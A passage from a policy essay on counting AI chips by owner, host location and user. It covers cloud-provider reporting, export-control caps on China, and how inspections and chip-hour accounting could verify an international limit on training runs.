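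Sales records are a poor substitute for a count by location. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after export controls took effect. A billing address may belong to a server manufacturer or a regional office, so the rise doesn't show how many chips were installed in Singapore or who used them.

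Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish similar layers in their work on compute sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the computing its AI depends on. They look at where data centres are, the nationality of the companies that own them and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The last layer explains how the United States can set conditions for a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia. A count by location is the wrong measure of a country's progress towards domestic computing power that no foreign government can restrict.

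Laws that use national totals rely on a basis for counting chips, sometimes without stating it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed the policy on selling certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A condition in the version filed with the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive for use in the United States. The limit applies by destination, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Indonesia don't count towards it. Buyers in China do have to check for unauthorised remote users of their chips.

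IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a bill under which officials would report to Congress each year on China's data centres and computing capacity and compare them with those of the United States and its partners. The report would have to state whether it counts chips by owner, host or customer. Counting chips in China on one side and chips owned by American companies worldwide on the other would exaggerate the American lead.

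### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud companies are the best source for a count by user, since they know which customer has which chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records on large AI customers for governments, verify what those customers do and act against violations. Counting would need little new information, because cloud companies already record chips and hours for billing.

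The main objection is privacy. Customers run confidential work in the cloud, and even the size of a contract can reveal a company's plans. Heim and colleagues reply that a supplier can estimate how much computation a customer has used, and whether it was training or inference, without reading its code or data. Their argument is stronger for the amount of computation than for its type. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify work from outside signs such as power use if a government were trying to hide it. Most commercial customers have less reason and less ability than a government to disguise their work. A duty to report only the number of chips, the hours and the customer's identity would also avoid the need to classify work, and a high threshold would exempt almost all customers.

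A developer that uses several suppliers can go unreported. If the reporting threshold is 100,000 H100e and a developer rents 60,000 from each of three cloud companies, none of them has to report it, although it has 180,000 in total. A regulator could lower the threshold for each supplier and add up the reports, provided every supplier identifies the customer by the same ultimate parent. Alternatively, the developer could report its own total, and the regulator could check it against the suppliers' records. Neither approach works fully if some suppliers are outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The November 2026 rule adds up capacity across data centres only when they are linked and share work, so it measures a pool of machines rather than everything a customer can use.

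When a company runs its own clusters, as xAI did at the end of 2025 and Google does for internal use, there is no supplier to report them. A rule requiring owners to report, like the one in the 2023 order, would cover these clusters. Chip makers' sales records could be used to check the owners' reports, but they become less useful as chips change hands.

Tracking chips would help against resale and smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, and the proposed Chip Security Act would make chip makers track advanced processors. But location data can't identify a remote user, and INF Tech's chips could have stayed in Indonesia for as long as they were in use.

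### Counting chips to verify an agreement

Chip counts might one day be part of an international agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart examine how governments could check each other's compliance with such an agreement, for example one not to train models above a certain size. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. Later, chips might confirm their own locations by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, though someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result.

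They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the data centres may be hard to find and only a few companies make advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search for large facilities could miss a big run.

Counting chips measures capacity, and the next step is to account for how that capacity was used. A data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors check parts of it, perhaps by repeating some of the calculations in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

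Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s, which gives it 438 million GPU-hours a year. If inspectors verify 95% of those hours, 21.9 million remain unverified. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, they could supply about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too little for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the country has ten such sites and can combine their unverified hours, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit on unverified hours therefore has to apply to the country as a whole.

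Chips missing from the register would matter even more. If a country had 1 million H100e and inspectors missed a tenth of them, the missed chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at the same utilisation, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. An estimate like Epoch AI's, which leaves out smuggling, is useful for comparing countries but far too imprecise to verify such a limit.

Scher and Thiergart believe that verification is probably feasible, even soon, if governments will allow intrusive inspections. Most technical methods for making inspections less intrusive still need years of development. Export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

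Rented chips complicate such an agreement because inspection rights depend on where the chips are. If the United States and China each allowed inspectors into every data centre on their territory, a Chinese developer could still train a model on chips rented in Malaysia, and an American developer could do the same in Brazil. The two governments would need to get the host countries to join or make their own companies disclose what they rent abroad.
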